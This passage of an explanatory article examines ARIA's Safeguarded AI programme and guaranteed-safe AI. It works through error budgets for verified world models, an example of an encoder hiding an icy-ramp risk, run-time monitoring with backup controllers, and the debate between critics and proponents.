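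*Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis by the current director, Nora Ammann, sets out the plan for world models. The programme aims to create a common formal language in which people and AI agents write and combine models of software, machines and physical processes. A single model could mix discrete steps, continuous motion and chance, and could contain neural networks as components. It would represent both known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that contribute to this language. Its intended uses include sound over-approximations of many application domains.

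After cybersecurity, Ammann names energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains, industrial processes and medical devices. She also includes scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, where verification may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. The programme ends in late 2027.

Learned latent models play little part in most of these domains. A program's memory, a warehouse's stock and a power grid's meter readings are already recorded, so no encoder has to infer the state from images. Ammann's list also includes robots in human environments, and those that rely on cameras would need an encoder.

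### One failure in a thousand episodes

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a policy provably meets its specification in a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the policy meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For this to guarantee at most one failure in 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$ must be at least 0.999, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most about one in a million. The smallest upper bound on transition error among Delgrange and colleagues' distilled models was 0.131, about 130,000 times as large.

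The budget also has to pay for failures that the model itself predicts. One kind of certificate on ARIA's list, the supermartingale, makes this visible. It is a function $W$ that gives every state a number from 0 to 1, gives every failure state a 1, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing is then at most $W(s_0)$, the number for the starting state. If the true transition probabilities differ from the model's by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation, $W$ can rise by $\varepsilon$ per step, so

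$$P(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}) \le W(s_0) + n\varepsilon.$$

A certificate with $W(s_0) = 0.0005$ uses half of the budget and leaves an $\varepsilon$ of one in two million.

Testing whether a model's error rate is below one in a million is simplest for a deterministic system, where each prediction is either right or wrong. If the error rate were one in a million, $N$ independent transitions would all match the model with probability $(1-10^{-6})^N$, which falls to 5% at about three million transitions. A tester who sees three million transitions without a mismatch can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a million. If there is one mismatch, the tester needs about 4.7 million transitions to make the same claim.

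Consecutive steps of one episode are not independent, so the tester would have to take one randomly chosen step from each of three million episodes, or treat whole episodes as units. With whole episodes, 2,995 without a mismatch show that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains one. But a tester who can run the finished policy for 2,995 episodes can also count accidents and, if there are none, conclude without any model that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains an accident.

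A model becomes worth the effort when testing the real policy directly is dangerous, or when one test has to serve many policies. Using one test for many policies brings back the coverage problem. If a new policy visits some situations up to 100 times as often as the tested one did, the average error in the test has to be 100 times smaller, and the tester needs 300 million transitions.

Random systems take far more data to test because a single outcome cannot show whether a predicted probability was right. Measuring a slip rate of 10% to within one in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about 350 billion moves. When latent states are real numbers, predictions never match exactly, so the tester has to accept some tolerance. If small differences grow by 1% per step and the controller does not correct them, a tolerance of 1 millimetre at each step can add up to an error of about 2 kilometres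 after 1,000 steps.

Short tasks are much easier to verify. If a system may fail once in 100 runs of 20 steps, its model can have an error of one in 2,000 per step, which takes about 6,000 matching transitions to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof simpler, but the risk still accumulates, and fifty deployments that each have a one in 100 chance of failure have a 40% chance of at least one failure.

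### Two states behind one code

These calculations assume that the tester can recognise a wrong prediction, but an encoder that merges two states can hide it. Suppose a ramp has two lanes. The robot never falls in the north lane, but the south lane is icy and it falls there half the time. The encoder records only that the robot is on the ramp. In the training data the robot uses the north lane on 99% of its visits, so the estimated risk of a fall is

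$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%.$$

More data narrow this estimate's 95% confidence interval, from about 0.36–0.64% after 10,000 visits to about 0.49–0.51% after a million. If the route through the south lane is slightly shorter, a planner picks it, because in the model both routes lead to the same code with the same risk. The verifier then certifies a policy that falls half the time as having a risk of 0.5%.

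The model's average one-step error on the training data is about 1%, 10,000 times the budget in the previous example. The model is off by 0.5 percentage points in the north lane and by 49.5 in the south lane. A test that compares predicted and observed codes shows no discrepancy, because the two errors cancel in the average.

Engineers often protect an estimated model with an uncertainty set. They place an interval around each transition probability and verify against the worst value inside it. The interval accounts for sampling error, but the ramp has no single probability of a fall, because the risk depends on how the robot got there. More visits shrink the interval around 0.5% and move its upper end further from the 50% risk that matters.

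The codes do not contain the information needed to decide how far to widen the interval. The same data would fit a hidden state that makes up 0.5% of visits and always ends in a fall, so a cautious designer would have to allow for a risk of 100%. A hidden state could also be too rare to have caused any recorded fall, and if the designer allowed for this in every code, the verifier could not certify anything.

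A sound set must contain the true probabilities of every state that shares the code. For the ramp, that set would contain 0 and 50%, and the verifier would correctly keep the robot off it. Building the set requires knowing which states the encoder has merged. An engineer can look for them by training a classifier to predict falls from the original images of the ramp. If the classifier does better than chance, the code mixes different risks. This test works only if the images show the difference and the data contain enough falls. In this example, 10,000 visits would include about 50 falls.

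Restricting the policy so that no situation becomes more than five times as common as in the data also limits the risk on the ramp to at most 2.5%.

### Testing a learned model

The case for learned models with measured errors is strongest where nobody can write down the dynamics. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that manual modelling may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. They prefer learning methods that keep a probability distribution over many candidate theories, so that a verifier can account for those the data have not ruled out. With more computation, the approximate distribution converges to the correct one. But if every candidate is a model of the codes, each one treats the two lanes as a single state, and the distribution also converges to the wrong risk.

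Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a test record can go out of date. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without intervention may stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

### Writing the model down

People can inspect the assumptions in a hand-built model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so an interpretable world model may be easier to obtain than an interpretable agent. Formal models of software have already worked in practice. Ammann points to the seL4 microkernel, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Even for software, formal models have limits, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified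 systems through physical properties of the hardware.

Outside software, building a model takes a lot of expert knowledge. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before it validated its applications. Language models could write such models as programs, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be a main challenge.

A written model can also contain learned parts. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an automated method that extracts the algorithm from a neural network trained to add numbers and writes it as Python code. His group then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark called it a toy example. A camera encoder has no equally short description, so a written model that includes one can still contain a merged ramp.

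The model can specify a set of possible behaviours for people instead of predicting one. It might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop must then stay at least 3 metres plus its own stopping distance away from the pedestrian. Such a model is easy to check and doesn't require modelling human psychology, but a robot that keeps this distance from everyone cannot move through a crowd.

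### Checking the model at run time

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup system. A self-driving car cannot simply switch off in traffic, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state. For some applications, Ammann plans to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together.

This arrangement lets the model be less accurate. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, about 10% of 1,000-step episodes contain a mismatch. The system still meets the budget of one failure in 1,000 episodes if the monitor and backup handle 99% of those mismatches safely. Testing the model to an error rate of one in 10,000 steps takes 30,000 transitions instead of three million.

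The 99% figure also needs evidence. Establishing it with 95% confidence requires 299 mismatches, all handled safely, which would take about three million steps at a rate of one mismatch per 10,000 steps. Engineers can save time by provoking mismatches, for example by covering a camera or placing an obstacle in the way, but they can provoke only the kinds they think of.

A monitor that compares codes with the model's predictions does not help on the icy ramp, because the two match until the robot falls. One fall does not contradict the model, which assigns it a probability of 0.5%. Two falls in two visits would, since the model assigns that a probability of 1 in 40,000.

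### The sceptics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about symbols rarely carry over to the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, software could not easily get accurate enough data about initial conditions. He says proponents of guaranteed-safe AI believe they can guarantee failure rates of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world.

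Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the framework does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. This answers the charge of overclaiming but not Dickson's practical objection, since limiting the probability of harm to one in 1,000 also requires a limit on the model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of that objection in their paper. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone, so they would infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty.

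In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proposals which depend on modelling biology require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, and the comments on it show where disagreement remains. One commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The method that works for a pedestrian's movements helps little here, because a person might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, so a verifier that allowed for every possible response could not approve any message. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The same commenter praised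 run-time monitoring but called it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. However, the proponents' guarantee is conditional on the model being right, and the monitor checks that condition. A third commenter agreed with much of the criticism but thought the plan to secure software was worth saving, and that plan is close to what ARIA now funds.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them easier to test. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem about capable agents supports a version of this claim. But a verifier could use an agent's knowledge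 of the world only if someone extracted it in a form the verifier can analyse, and the extraction method in the theorem's proof can miss the rare transitions that cause accidents.

### Who could check the theorems' assumptions

Several results from the theory of learned representations would supply a missing part of a guarantee if their assumptions held.

| Result | Contribution to a guarantee | What someone has to check | Who could check it |
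|---|---|---|---|
| MusIK's policy cover | test data from every latent state that some policy can reach often enough | few latent states, each image from only one of them, and the true decoder among the candidates | a site operator with a second way of measuring the state |
| Sum of one-step errors | a limit on a tested policy's risk | errors against the true state, on that policy's own visits | an independent tester with such measurements |
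| Deep SPI's limit on policy changes | a limit on how far a new policy moves away from the data | the probability of every action before and after the update | the developer, or an auditor with both policies |
| Proper value equivalence | the correct risk, if the only reward is a penalty for failure | correct values for all policies from every state | the author of a small simulator |
| Tian and colleagues' result for linear systems | a near-optimal encoder and controller | linear, stable dynamics with Gaussian noise, and quadratic costs | control engineers, for equipment near its normal operating point |

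Sample size is an obstacle in addition to the assumptions, since MusIK's proven sample size was about $10^{45}$ episodes for a combination lock. A developer who relies on value equivalence would also have to retrain and recheck the model whenever a regulator adds a new kind of accident to the specification.

Realizability is the hardest assumption to confirm in advance, but a site operator can test the finished decoder by comparing its output with the true state on thousands of images. However, an operator who can measure the true state could often give it directly to the controller, without a decoder. The theorems are therefore most useful where the true state is hard to measure, which is also where their assumptions are hardest to check.

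An exception is a site that can measure the state during testing but not in normal use. A warehouse operator could install a motion-capture system for a month and record the true position of every robot, person and forklift alongside the camera images. Amortila and colleagues' reduction for revealed states would then apply if the set of candidate decoders contains the true one, and the operator could use the same records to check whether the encoder merges safe and dangerous states. The result would cover the conditions of that month, and somebody, such as a safety inspector, would have to judge whether the warehouse still resembles them in winter, with wet floors and different lighting.
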